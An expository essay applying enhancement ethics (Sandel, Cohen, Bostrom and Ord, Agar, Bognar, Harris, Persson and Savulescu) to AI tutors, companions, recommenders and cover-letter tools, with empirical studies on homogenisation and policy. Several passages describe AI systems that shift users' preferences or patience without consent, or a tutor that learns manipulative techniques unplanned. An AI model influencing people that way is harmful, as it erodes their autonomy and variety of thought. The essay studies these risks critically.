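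Parents have to decide sooner than that, and presumed consent can help somewhat. Habermas doesn't require it for ordinary upbringing, because a child can contest what her parents do. When she can't contest an AI system's aims or undo its effects, that reason doesn't apply, and her parents need good reason to think she would agree later. Habermas would presume consent only to prevent extreme evils, which is too strict for teaching, so Pugh's standard of what parents can reasonably believe is a better guide. Programs that teach a child to read, or that let a child who can't speak talk to her family, easily meet that standard. An AI companion that is a child's closest friend from the age of four does not, because nobody can yet tell her parents what she would be agreeing to.

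## Is there a reason to leave human capacities and preferences as they are?

If the girl grew up and thanked her parents for making her patient, that would ease most worries about whether her life is her own. Sandel thinks something could still be wrong, and that the fault would lie with her parents. He doesn't argue from the child's freedom because, like Bostrom, he thinks she wouldn't have chosen her genes even if they had been left to chance. The child's freedom also couldn't explain why people are uneasy about adults who enhance themselves.

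### Talents as gifts

Sandel objects to the "drive to mastery", a wish to remake nature, including human nature, to suit our purposes. He thinks it makes people forget that their talents are not wholly their own doing. He compares two baseball players, Pete Rose, who had no great natural gifts and succeeded through grit, and Joe DiMaggio, who made the game look effortless. If fans cared only about effort, they would have little reason to admire DiMaggio. Sandel concludes that sport is a celebration of natural gifts as well as effort, and that genetically altered athletes would corrupt it.

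Sandel finds the same respect for gifts in parenthood. People choose their friends and spouses partly for their qualities, but they have to love whichever child arrives. He thinks this teaches parents what the theologian William F. May calls "openness to the unbidden". May thinks parents need both accepting love, which affirms a child as she is, and transforming love, which tries to make her better. Sandel also approves of curing sick children, because healing lets their natural capacities flourish. But he objects when the urge to transform takes over, whether parents alter their child's genes or fill her timetable with lessons.

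Sandel predicts that enhancement would make us less humble, since parents who could choose their children's traits would get less practice at living with what they didn't choose. It would also make people responsible for more. A basketball coach who now blames a player for being out of position might one day blame him for being too short. Enhancement would also weaken solidarity. Healthy people subsidise the sick through insurance partly because nobody knows who will fall ill, and if genetic tests could predict this, the healthy would leave the pool. Sandel fears that successful people would feel they owed the less successful nothing if they no longer saw their own talents as luck, though he admits this is more speculative.

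### Kamm's reply

*Looking for the Kernel of Truth in Sandel's The Case Against Perfection* (Kurtulmuş, 2018) sets out Kamm's account of what it means to desire mastery. Most people who want mastery want it for the sake of something else, such as a child's health, so they value things outside their own will. Others may want it for its own sake but want other things too, and they can still be delighted by good fortune they never planned. Kamm then imagines a scientist who cares only about mastering nature and is looking for a cure for congenital blindness. He may not be admirable, but he is surely allowed to look for the cure. So even if enhancement did express a bad desire, that wouldn't make it wrong.

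Sandel replied in 2007 that he objected to enhancement as a "habit of mind and way of being" and had never meant to accuse everyone who uses it of a bad motive. He argued that this habit could wear away practices such as unconditional love for children even if each parent meant well. He added that people who change themselves to fit the world are less free than they think, because they have given up on changing the world instead.

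This reply avoids the problem raised by the blindness case, but much of it now depends on predictions about how people will come to think. Bostrom and Savulescu (2008), in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, call the feared effect contingent and speculative, and suggest that memory pills could carry a label listing loss of openness to the unbidden as a side effect. Kurtulmuş points out that luck would still separate two people with equally good genes, so the successful would still have reason to feel fortunate. Danaher agrees that solidarity is valuable but thinks its value is easy to overestimate. Sandel has better support for his claim about responsibility, since he can point to sports teams where players who take the field without stimulants are criticized for "playing naked".

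Kass, who shares many of Sandel's worries, thinks the idea of a gift doesn't help, because nature also gives us smallpox and Alzheimer's disease. Hauskeller (2011), in *Human Enhancement and the Giftedness of Life*, replies that Kass has confused gifts with things that are merely given. A gift has to be good for the person who receives it, and she can't have earned it or have a right to it. By this definition smallpox isn't a gift, but we have to know which of our traits are good before we can tell which ones are gifts.

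### Who is guilty of mastery when nobody meant it?

Parents who choose a gene or buy a tutor are trying to shape their child, so Sandel's complaint is at least about something they are doing. The complaint is harder to apply to a video app whose recommender makes its users slightly less patient over a year, if the developers set it to increase viewing time and never thought about patience.

Sandel's complaint about the desire for mastery doesn't fit most of the video app's users, who only wanted to watch videos. It would fit a user who has an AI coach score his sleep, moods and conversations and correct whatever falls short. Sandel could also fairly object to the app's developers, who want a kind of mastery over how other people spend their evenings. But on Hauskeller's reading, Sandel thinks enhancement is wrong mainly because the enhancer loses her humility. That would make the developers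 the app's main victims, which would be a strange conclusion.

Nobody intended the users to lose patience. *Mastery Without Mystery* (Kahane 2011) distinguishes unbidden events that someone else chose, such as a speaker's last-minute cancellation of a talk, from those that nobody chose, such as the sunrise. The users' impatience is somewhere between the two, like the fear of disappointing people that a tutor might accidentally teach a girl. Openness to the unbidden can't always be a virtue, because then the users ought to accept their impatience, and a developer who tested for such effects and prevented them would be guilty of a drive to mastery. Sandel can avoid these implications by saying that impatience isn't a gift, but then he is objecting to harm and carelessness, as people with no interest in giftedness would.

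Kahane rejects Sandel's case against enhancement but accepts one worry, which applies more to AI than to genetic enhancement. A child who immediately gets everything she wants can forget that the world isn't under her control. Kahane thinks that respecting other people's choices already gives us a sense of our limits. An AI companion makes no choices that its user has to respect, so spending time with it doesn't give the user that sense.

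AI could also increase responsibility in the way Sandel fears. Once every pupil has a good tutor on her phone, a teacher may blame a pupil for a poor mark that he would once have put down to a lack of talent. AI could make people more humble or less. The letting agent who writes her letters with a chatbot is reminded every day that they aren't wholly her own doing, but she may ignore the reminder.

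### Cohen's conservatism

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a reason to conserve things that doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on religion. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. Suppose a village has an old stone bridge worth 10 on some scale of value, and engineers offer to replace it with one worth 11. Someone who wanted as much value as possible would accept. Cohen's conservative would keep the old bridge, knowing that the new one would be worth more. The bias is not absolute (Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, *Finding Oneself in the Other*), so she might accept a bridge worth 50.

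Cohen explains this by two ways of valuing. A person can value the bridge as the particular thing it is, and not only for how much value it has. She can also value it for its relation to her, perhaps because her father proposed to her mother on it. Cohen adds, much like Sandel, that people must accept some things as given.

His argument applies more naturally to preferences than to capacities. If a tutor improves a girl's memory, nothing valuable is lost, because she can still do everything she could before. But Georgia's assistant gradually replaced her love of philosophy, which was valuable, with a liking for finished tasks. On Cohen's view, that loss counts against the change even if she is now a little more satisfied, and even though nobody intended it.

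Kurtulmuş describes a case in which improving a capacity destroys a preference. A pill would raise your IQ beyond the human range, but afterwards you might find number theory deeply gratifying and playing with your daughter dull. Kurtulmuş thinks you would have a reason to refuse the pill, though taking it wouldn't be morally wrong. Kurtulmuş also borrows an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, in which a pill would leave you wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and would make you more satisfied over your lifetime. Someone who would swap all her aims for easier ones whenever that increased her total satisfaction would hardly have an identity. A recommender system that raised its users' satisfaction by making them easier to please would change them in the same way as Arneson's pill, but slowly and without their consent.

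Other philosophers agree with Cohen that we should keep the bridge but give different reasons. Quigley (2024) argues in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that people become attached to the things in their lives and that breaking an attachment hurts. Sass (2021) points out in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* that people who care only about good outcomes can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. The old bridge might then be worth 12, and the village would give up no value by keeping it.

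These explanations have different implications for AI. If the pain of separation is what matters, Georgia has little to complain about when an assistant changes her too slowly to hurt. If history matters, her love of philosophy has an advantage over a new taste because she has had it since she was fifteen. But Cohen's bias is awkward on any of these accounts, because once Georgia has come to love the law, that love is also an existing thing of value, and she has the same kind of reason to keep it.

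### The reversal test

Defenders of enhancement suspect that people often prefer things as they are just because they are used to them. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call this preference status quo bias when it is a mistake, and they cite experiments to show that the bias is common. In one, researchers asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. One group had a much more reliable supply than the other. In that group, 60.2 percent chose the service they had, and 5.7 percent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among customers with the less reliable supply, 58.3 percent chose the service they had, and 5.8 percent chose the more reliable one.

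Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias in ethics, which they apply to intelligence. Someone who thinks that safely raising people's intelligence would do more harm than good will almost certainly deny that lowering it would do more good than harm. She is therefore committed to thinking that our present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. But intelligence could have been at many different levels, and few of them can be local optima, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if ours were one. Unless she can explain why it is, we should suspect status quo bias.

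Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations she might give:

- **Evolution has already found the best level.** This may be true of the size of the heart relative to the body. But larger brains once cost our ancestors scarce food and made births more dangerous, and these costs are now much lower. Evolution also favours having descendants, which isn't the same as living well.
- **The change would be too disruptive.** Schools might have to rewrite their curricula, but they would do that once, and the benefits would be permanent.
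- **The risks are too great.** There may be unexpected gains as well as losses. A tribe of early hominids debating whether to become as clever as modern humans could not have foreseen music or poetry.
- **The change wouldn't benefit us, because it would turn us into other people.** Small changes wouldn't do that. Children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

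Their double reversal test is meant to deal with all four replies. In it, a poison gets into the water supply and can't be removed. It will cause mild brain damage, but scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by just enough to make up for it. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than they were before it came. It would be absurd for them to put more poison in the water to stay as they are. Bostrom and Ord argue that if it is good to let intelligence rise now, it would also have been good to raise it by the same amount if there had never been any poison.

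The test doesn't favour every enhancement. Making everyone four inches taller would mean altering clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit, so it is reasonable to want neither an increase nor a decrease in height. Bostrom and Ord also say that Sandel may pass the test, because he objects to parents having more control over their children's traits and seems to think they should have less than they do now.

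One weakness of the poison story is that the only ways to keep intelligence down are to poison people or operate on their brains, and we might recoil from doing that to anyone, whatever level of intelligence we thought best. Bostrom and Ord accept that causing something and allowing it may differ morally here, but they are asking only about consequences, and they see no difference in consequences that could be decisive.

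Cohen's conservative doesn't have to claim that the present state is the best one nearby, because she admits that a replacement might be better and turns it down anyway. Bostrom and Ord would ask why this isn't just status quo bias. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers the answer, on Cohen's behalf, that certain properties of a thing can themselves make it worth conserving, so the reason to keep it isn't that it is already here. This helps someone who wants to keep a bridge or a love of philosophy, but it does less for someone who opposes greater intelligence, unless she can name something valuable that greater intelligence would destroy.

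### Should the recommender make people more patient?

Suppose the video app's users once valued a reward promised for later at 60% of what it would be worth now, and after a year with the recommender they value it at 57%. Most people would call that a change for the worse. But many of them would also object if the developers offered to adjust the recommender to raise the figure to 63% instead.

Bostrom and Ord would ask people who want to leave patience at 0.60 why that level is a good one. Evolution didn't adapt it to pensions or exams, and schools, advertisers and earlier apps have all influenced it since. Too much patience carries some risk, because very patient people may stay for years in jobs they should leave. But it would be surprising if that risk began to outweigh the benefits at exactly 0.60.

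The double reversal test supports the same conclusion. Imagine that a craze for ten-second videos threatens to lower children's patience to 0.57, and schools use an AI tutor to keep it at 0.60. When the craze ends, the tutor's effect remains, and patience rises to 0.63. Hardly anyone would want the schools to lower it back to 0.60.

Users can better reply that they don't want a company changing their patience in either direction without asking. This reply doesn't assume that 0.60 is the best level, so the reversal test doesn't count against it. We can check whether this is their real objection by asking if they would mind an app they had chosen in order to become more patient. If they wouldn't, they were objecting to the secrecy; otherwise, they need another reason.

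A deeper difficulty is that patience is partly a preference, and people use their preferences to judge whether a change is good. The table shows how users at each level would choose between 10 points of enjoyment now and a larger number later.

| Value of a later point | 10 now or 16 later | 10 now or 17 later |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 16 feels like 9.12, so they take the 10 | 17 feels like 9.69, so they take the 10 |
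| 0.60 | 16 feels like 9.60, so they take the 10 | 17 feels like 10.20, so they wait |
| 0.63 | 16 feels like 10.08, so they wait | 17 feels like 10.71, so they wait |

A user at 0.60 thinks that people at 0.57 are wrong to turn down the 17, and that people at 0.63 are wrong to wait for the 16. By her own standards, a change in either direction would lead her to choose badly. She hasn't made a mistake, and it is no coincidence that her own level seems best to her. With preferences like this one, everyone judges their own level best, including people at 0.57 and 0.63.

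This is an inference from how the reversal test works, and Bostrom and Ord do not make it themselves. It doesn't help defenders of the status quo, since users whom the app has already moved to 0.57 will be just as satisfied with 0.57. Bostrom and Ord could reply that someone applying the test should make a sound ethical judgement rather than consult her own preferences. She could look at people's debts, for instance, or their health at seventy. The test would then work as it does for intelligence, but only after she had decided how much a healthy old age matters compared with a pleasant youth, and patient and impatient people disagree about that.

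## Does it matter who chooses the changes and who receives them?

Patient and impatient people disagree about how patient it is best to be, and a government that settled the matter would be taking sides. Liberals about enhancement would leave the decision to individuals or, for children, to their parents. Nozick proposed this in a 1974 footnote that Singer quotes at length in *Shopping at the Genetic Supermarket*. Nozick complained that biologists worry about which types of person to design and who should control the process, when they could instead run a supermarket that fills parents' orders "within certain moral limits". He thought the supermarket's great virtue was that it "involves no centralized decision fixing the future of human type(s)".

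### Many parents, few developers

Agar turned the footnote into a policy under which the state would encourage companies to develop enhancements and make sure parents understood them, and parents would choose according to their own idea of a good life. Fowler's *In Defence of State Directed Enhancement* describes two limits that Agar sets. Parents may not reduce their child's real freedom, meaning the range of things she could do or be, and they may not add to unjust prejudice, for instance by choosing white children if that would make life harder for racial minorities.

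Agar expects people to stay varied under this policy because parents can select a child's capacities but not what the child will do with them. Sparrow (2010), in *Liberalism and Eugenics*, gives the example of a boy whose parents make him seven feet two, which is lucky if he wants to play basketball but not if he wants to be a jockey. Parents who can't control what their son will want have good reason to choose traits that help in almost any life. Sparrow writes of Agar, "If we could engineer life plans, his argument would collapse."

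An AI tutor that could make the tall boy love basketball would remove his parents' reason for caution, and Georgia's assistant moved her towards the law without anyone trying. Fowler objects that Agar has no argument against manipulation so successful that the child never thinks of rejecting her parents' plan, since her capacities will always suit the life she wants. This objection seemed rather theoretical when applied to genetic changes, but it is less so for an AI system that talks to a child every day.

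The other safeguard was that many people would choose. If 100,000 couples each decide how patient their child should be, some will aim too high and others too low. But if a company with 100 million users trains its tutor to prolong sessions, the same mistake affects all of them. Keeping the state out doesn't prevent this, because it can happen without any government planning a type of person and even when each family buys the tutor freely.

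A defender of the supermarket can point to competition, which works for faults customers can see, because unhappy customers will go elsewhere. Parents can compare two tutors' prices and lessons in an afternoon, but they can't compare how each will have changed a child's patience after ten years. The competitors may also be alike, or use the same underlying model. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) reviews the literature on "algorithmic monoculture", the worry that when many people rely on one model, their decisions and errors become correlated.

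Leaving the choice to many people also has problems. Sparrow warns that parents who respond to the same prejudices could produce a society that is overwhelmingly white, blond and heterosexual, even if nobody planned it. Some mistakes are also easier to fix when only a few developers make the choices. A regulator can inspect those developers but not the motives of millions of parents, and a developer can quickly correct a tutor for everyone who uses it. Fowler would have the state direct enhancement much as it directs schooling, with a compulsory minimum and some public funding. This looks more workable for AI tutors than for embryos, since schools already decide what to teach and which products to buy.

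### When everyone has it

Some advantages shrink as more people get them. Singer points out that there is no advantage in being six feet three if the average height is six feet six. Economists call such advantages positional goods, because their value depends on how a person compares with others. Education is partly positional too, since, as Fowler says, the value of a prestigious degree depends on how many other people have one as good or better.

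Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, models the problem as a game. We can apply it to two students competing for one university place worth 1 point. If neither uses AI, each has an even chance, worth 0.5. If only one uses it, that student gets the place. If both use it, their chances are even again, but they also bear the social costs of everyone using it, which Bognar calls *c*. The table shows one student's payoff.

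| | Her rival refrains | Her rival uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| She refrains | 0.5 | 0 |
| She uses AI | 1 | (1 − *c*) / 2 |

If *c* is 0.5, each student gets 0.25 when both use AI (the bottom right payoff). Each does better with AI whatever the other does, so both use it, even though they could have had 0.5. If *c* is 2, the bottom right payoff is −0.5, and each student wants to use AI only if the other doesn't. Bognar expects the better-off to be the ones who go ahead in such cases, because they can more easily bear or avoid the harm. But *c* can also be negative, for example −1, in which case both students get 1 point and there is no reason to hold either of them back.

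An AI system that writes admissions essays probably has a positive *c*, since the essays are of little use once the university has chosen. An AI chemistry tutor may well have a negative *c*. A student who isn't admitted still knows more chemistry, and Buchanan argues that abilities such as intelligence become more useful when other people have them too. Bognar accepts this but says that only evidence can show whether such benefits outweigh the waste. The objection from positional goods therefore applies best to AI that improves a pupil's results without changing the pupil.

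### What happened to the cover letter

Job applications are a good test because people write them almost entirely to compete with one another. In April 2023 the freelancing platform Freelancer.com gave some of its members a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job with one click. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied 5 million letters from before and after the launch. Using the tool raised a worker's chance of hearing back from an employer by about 3.6 percentage points, from an average of 7%. That estimate is fairly uncertain, and the benefit tapered off after two months.

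Meanwhile, employers paid less attention to the letters. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the employer replied fell by 51 percent, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79 percent. This is what one would expect of a positional good, although some workers were surely also using GPT-4, which had come out a month before the tool.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated who loses when cover letters stop being informative. Before AI, a well-tailored letter helped an applicant on Freelancer.com as much as asking for 26 dollars less. Good workers found such letters easier to write, so the letters gave employers some evidence of ability. In a simulated market where employers learn nothing from letters, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often, partly because more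 able workers tend to charge more and could no longer use a letter to show why.

The total loss in that simulation was only about 1 percent of what workers and employers gain from the market. When parents compete to make their children taller, they waste money on a treatment whose benefits cancel out. Here, applicants save time because they no longer have to write the letters, and the loss comes from employers making worse choices. By reducing the effort of competing, AI weakens Bognar's objection but doesn't remove it.

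### Keeping up

Once enough people have an advantage, going without it becomes a handicap. Knowledge at Wharton describes a great cover letter in the age of ChatGPT as "a prerequisite rather than a differentiator". A freelancer who enjoys writing her own letters can still do so, but she will send fewer than applicants who use ChatGPT. Employers who can't tell her letters from a machine's also have no reason to reward the effort.

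How bad the pressure gets depends on the technology. *Enhancement and obsolescence* argues that an "enhanced rat race" is likely only under certain conditions, including how fast enhancements improve and whether people can update the ones they have. Genetic enhancements are hard to update. A child given the best genes available in 2040 might be competing at twenty with younger people who have much better ones. An AI user can switch to a new model the day it comes out, so she is less likely to become obsolete, but she has to keep paying and may have to learn a new way of working every few months.

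The race could also end if employers stop reading cover letters. The economist Judd Kessler told Fortune (2026) that he expects cover letters to disappear, because everyone will have AI write good ones and employers will ignore them. He thinks whom an applicant knows will matter more. Cui and colleagues found a milder shift, with employers relying slightly more on workers' past reviews. Both changes would spare applicants a chore but hurt newcomers, who have neither reviews nor contacts.

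### Does cheap AI narrow the gap?

Singer considers unequal access the most serious objection to the genetic supermarket. Rich parents already buy their children better schools, and with genetic enhancement they could also buy them advantages that the grandchildren would inherit. Inequality in AI isn't inherited in that way, because a poor family that gets a good AI tutor this year has the same tutor as a rich family, whatever their grandparents could afford.

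Some evidence also suggests that AI helps weaker performers most. On Freelancer.com, the best writers' letters improved only half as much as the weakest writers'. *Labor market signals* (2026) likewise found that AI improved the letters of lower-quality applicants most. But these applicants didn't get more interviews, because the improvements were in standard passages that recruiters give little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants might be using AI, they valued good letters written by people more highly.

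Price matters even when AI is cheap. Freelancer.com offered its tool only to members on plans costing at least 8.95 dollars a month. Bognar doubts that falling prices would solve the problem, because by the time everyone can afford one enhancement, the rich have moved on to the next. The total cost of keeping up can rise even while each product gets cheaper. AI companies that give away an older model and charge for the newest one fit this description fairly well. Whether this matters depends on how much better the newest model is for the job, and a pupil revising fractions may lose nothing by using last year's model.

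Erler and Müller point out that some people may also benefit more than others because they are better at using digital tools. Most freelancers who used the letter tool sent its drafts almost unchanged. Those who had written better letters before AI tended to spend longer editing, and longer editing was associated with more job offers. Cui and colleagues also found this correlation when they compared applications by the same worker, but people may edit more when they have a good chance of getting the job. If editing does help, better writers would keep an advantage even with equal access to the tool.

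Bognar and Fowler both favour public provision, though neither thinks it always possible. For AI, public provision is at least affordable. Schools could pay for a tutor that makes pupils do the work themselves, so that poorer pupils aren't left with a free chatbot that does it for them.

### Are people becoming more alike?

Singer's remaining worry about the supermarket is that it would make people less varied. Researchers have tested something close to this with AI, though they have mostly measured what people write, not what they are like. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) summarises earlier results. Doshi and Hauser found that stories written with AI help were individually more creative but more similar to one another, and Anderson and colleagues found the same convergence when people used ChatGPT to come up with ideas.

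The more recent experiments show that the stage at which people use AI matters. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors. Some worked alone, some got ideas from an AI system, and some thought of their own metaphor and used the AI to polish the explanation. The table shows how similar the metaphors in each group were, with higher numbers meaning more similar.

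| | Native speakers | Non-native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI polishes the explanation | 0.426 | 0.409 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |

Without AI, the non-native speakers gave more varied answers, perhaps because they could draw on the idioms of another language. When the AI supplied ideas, the answers in both groups became more alike, and the difference in variety between the groups was no longer detectable. When the AI polished people's answers, the metaphors stayed almost as varied. But when Dong and Yakura also compared the explanations, they found that polishing had made the answers more alike too, so people kept their own ideas but lost some of their own style.

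Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, found something similar with 427 short stories. Each story went through six stages of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Stories made entirely by AI got higher marks for creativity than those made entirely by people, but varied less. When a person did the planning and AI did the rest, the stories were more varied without getting lower marks for creativity, and they stayed more varied through all the AI stages that followed. A human reviser also added variety but lowered the marks, while a human writer or reviewer made much less difference. People tended to cut or transform the text they received, whereas the AI kept it and elaborated.

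These experiments don't show that AI makes people's minds more alike. Someone who accepts a chatbot's metaphor one day may come up with her own the next. Testing whether AI homogenises preferences would require comparing people after months of use, with the AI switched off. Some variety also isn't worth keeping. Singer himself welcomes the loss of variety in lifespan that comes from fewer people dying young. But a society in which everyone consults the same adviser could lose ideas that nobody meant to give up. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several assistants with different roles might expose writers to a wider range of possibilities than a single one, but also distract them more.

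Writers have little reason to protect this variety themselves. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, independent judges generally rated writers who had taken ideas from AI higher. Taking those ideas helped individual writers but made the whole collection duller. The choice of metaphors here has the same structure as the choice of height in Bognar's game.

### The freedom to change and to refuse

Cognitive liberty is a person's freedom to decide about changes to her own mind. Wrye Sententia and Richard Glen Boire, the American campaigners who popularised the term in the early 2000s, meant it to protect both people who want a mind-altering drug and people who refuse one. Erler and Müller discuss only the second protection, which they describe as freedom from unwanted interference with one's neural processes.

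Erler and Müller's main example is an employer who makes her staff wear headbands that monitor their attention. They are not sure this is wrong in itself, since employers already require training that improves people's work. It depends on whether employees have a right to let their minds wander now and then. They add that staff may feel they are under oppressive surveillance. Surveillance seems the more serious complaint, because a training course ends and employees can let their minds wander during it.

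The freedom to seek change matters just as much when the change comes through AI. An adult who asks a chatbot to help her become more patient, or less shy, is exercising that freedom, and a law against all AI that alters preferences would take it from her. It would be better to restrict changes that people haven't asked for. A right to refuse AI can stop employers from requiring it, but it can't do much about the pressure to keep up with competitors. A freelancer may have every legal right to write without AI and still lose work to people who use it.

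### What the rules cover

Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The company needn't have intended the harm, which is sensible because a tutor could learn to use the weeping fox without anyone planning it. But the threshold for harm is high. The chatbot that gets a student to study by mentioning her mother's sacrifices would probably be legal, because fifty minutes of chemistry does her no significant harm. A recommender that makes 100 million people slightly less patient might also be legal, if regulators looked for significant harm to any one person.

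Laws on companion chatbots rely more on disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to tell users who might otherwise be misled that they are talking to a machine, and to remind children every three hours to take a break. It also requires a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. Reminders may help a child who has lost track of time, but many users already know that their companion is a machine and are attached to it anyway.

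According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Companions*, nearly three in four American teenagers have used an AI companion and half use one regularly. It describes law professor Clare Huntington's proposal to borrow from family law, which already deals with unequal power and neglect in close relationships. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero would instead let users sue for defective design or failure to warn. Her approach suits cases where a company never checked what its AI tutor was doing to children, because the family wouldn't have to show that anyone meant to manipulate the children.

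Developers' own documents go further than these laws in one respect. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because Claude talks to so many people that even a mild nudge could make their opinions more alike. In the Model Spec, its guidelines for how its models should behave, OpenAI tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own. Both companies recognise a danger that Nozick's supermarket was supposed to rule out, but they respond with another central decision, which they can revise whenever they like.

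A model that isn't designed to influence people can still make their work more alike, as the one that supplied metaphors presumably did. Dong and Yakura's results suggest that an assistant could remedy this simply by asking for the user's own idea before offering any. But judges preferred the metaphors that began with the AI's ideas, so a company that added this step might lose customers to one that didn't. Bognar's usual solution to such a game is to change the payoffs for everyone at once, which here would mean a rule binding all developers.

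## Should AI be used to make people morally better?

Some enhancements help one person at another's expense, as when two students compete for one university place. Moral improvement seems different, because when someone becomes kinder or fairer, the people around her usually gain. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, used this point to argue that biomedical enhancement isn't always wrong. On his definition, a person morally enhances herself if she changes herself in a way she can reasonably expect to give her better motives, taken together, than she would otherwise have had.

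People disagree about which motives are good, so Douglas looked for changes that almost any moral theory would count as improvements. He suggested weakening a person's aversion to a racial group, or her impulse to violence. Racial aversion is a bad motive in itself, and it also distorts good ones, for instance by biasing someone who is trying to weigh two people's claims fairly. Violent impulses are harder to judge, because aggression may be the right response when you see one person attack another. Douglas therefore claimed only that weakening some emotions would improve some people in some circumstances.

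Suppose a landlord called Martin has two applicants for a flat. A nurse applied first, then the son of an old friend. Martin prefers the son and tells himself that this is because he knows the family. But the nurse is Nigerian, and Martin is ashamed that he has always felt uneasy around Black people. Douglas thinks it would probably be permissible for Martin to take a pill that weakened this unease, if he chose to do so freely and it had no side effects.

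In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), Harris doubts that such a pill would work, because he thinks racial aversion, unlike a fear of spiders, rests largely on false beliefs, which education can correct. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*, Douglas replies that Harris denies only that anything could weaken the aversion directly, not that weakening it would be an improvement. Terbeck and colleagues reported in 2012 that the heart drug propranolol reduced implicit racial bias, so a direct effect seems possible, though a lower score on a bias test doesn't show that someone would choose tenants more fairly. Harris also worries that a drug would weaken good aversions, such as the revulsion we should feel towards a torturer, along with bad ones.

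### Survival and the freedom to fall

In a 2008 paper that Harris quotes, Savulescu and the philosopher Ingmar Persson argued that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Science increasingly lets small groups, or even one person, kill millions, they argued, and among billions of people a few will want to. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science, increasing this danger until moral enhancement caught up. They concluded that safe, effective moral enhancement should be compulsory if anyone ever develops it. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), they add that traditional moral education probably won't be enough.

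Harris disputes the first step with two examples. In December 2009 a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, overpowered within moments a man who was trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Smallpox vaccination has saved far more people. These examples show that people can do great good quickly, but both are cases of preventing harm, and prevention has to work every time. Harris is more convincing when he points out that careless or foolish people can also cause catastrophes, which better motives wouldn't prevent, and that slowing science down would lead to deaths too.

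Harris's best-known objection is that if a treatment made it impossible for people to do wrong, they would no longer be free to choose to do right, and "There is no virtue in doing what you must." He quotes the God of Milton's *Paradise Lost*, who made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall".

Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, defend a thought experiment that tests this objection. A computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts. When someone is about to decide to commit murder, torture or rape, it changes his mind before he notices. It does not intervene in petty theft or tax evasion. Someone who never considers murder lives exactly as he would have without the machine. Persson and Savulescu compare him to a man who stays in a room because he wants to, unaware that the door is locked. They say the man stays freely because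 the lock played no part in his decision.

Harris (2016) answers with two cases of his own in *Moral Blindness*. Suppose the authorities have secretly cancelled your passport, but you never try to travel. Or suppose a seriously ill woman keeps a lethal dose of painkillers in case her life becomes unbearable, but the God Machine has replaced them with sugar pills. Harris thinks you and the woman have both lost something, even if neither of you ever finds out.

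He seems right that people can lose a freedom they never try to use. But losing the freedom to murder differs from losing your passport, because nobody is entitled to murder. Persson and Savulescu argue that any value in the freedom to commit such acts is tiny compared with the harm to the victims. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, also thinks defenders of the freedom to fall have yet to explain why it should outweigh the value of people behaving morally.

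Harris has a better case when he asks who would control the machine. If it could think for itself, it might decide that sight leads people into temptation and make all future children blind. Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could review the list of acts the machine prevents, though it could never remove the killing of innocent people. That review would help, but someone would still have to decide which acts the assembly could never remove.

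The God Machine is also a poor model of moral enhancement, as Persson and Savulescu admit, because it controls what people do without improving their motives. According to *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, several writers doubt that a change in behaviour is enough if someone's moral reasoning and will stay the same. A drug that made people more sympathetic would change their motives. Persson and Savulescu believe that women are generally more sympathetic than men, and neither they nor Harris thinks that this makes women less free. Martin's pill would also leave him able to turn the nurse down. The objection from freedom is therefore stronger against controlling people than against changing their motives.

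### Three designs for a moral assistant

A few proposals for AI resemble the God Machine. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) calls them "exhaustive" because the machine makes the moral decisions and people obey. The philosopher Eric Dietrich goes further and thinks humans should make way for morally superior robots. Most proposals, though, leave moral decisions to the user.

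Savulescu and Hannah Maslen proposed an early design of this kind in 2015. As Lara and Deckers describe it, the user chooses values from a list and ranks them, and the system recommends whatever best fits that ranking. It also monitors the user's body and surroundings for things that could impair judgement, such as lack of sleep, hunger, drugs, heat or noise.

Giubilini and Savulescu (2017), in *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, developed the idea further. They started from Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the facts, is impartial and consistent, and isn't swayed by emotion. Their artificial moral advisor would have similar qualities but would apply the user's own values. It would work in four steps:

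1. It asks the user what he thinks is right in various situations and works out rules from his answers. He could instead choose a version that experts have prepared, such as a Catholic or a utilitarian one.
2. It gathers the facts that matter according to those rules.
3. It compares the options and ranks them by how well they fit his values.
4. He decides whether to follow its advice, and it remembers his values for next time.

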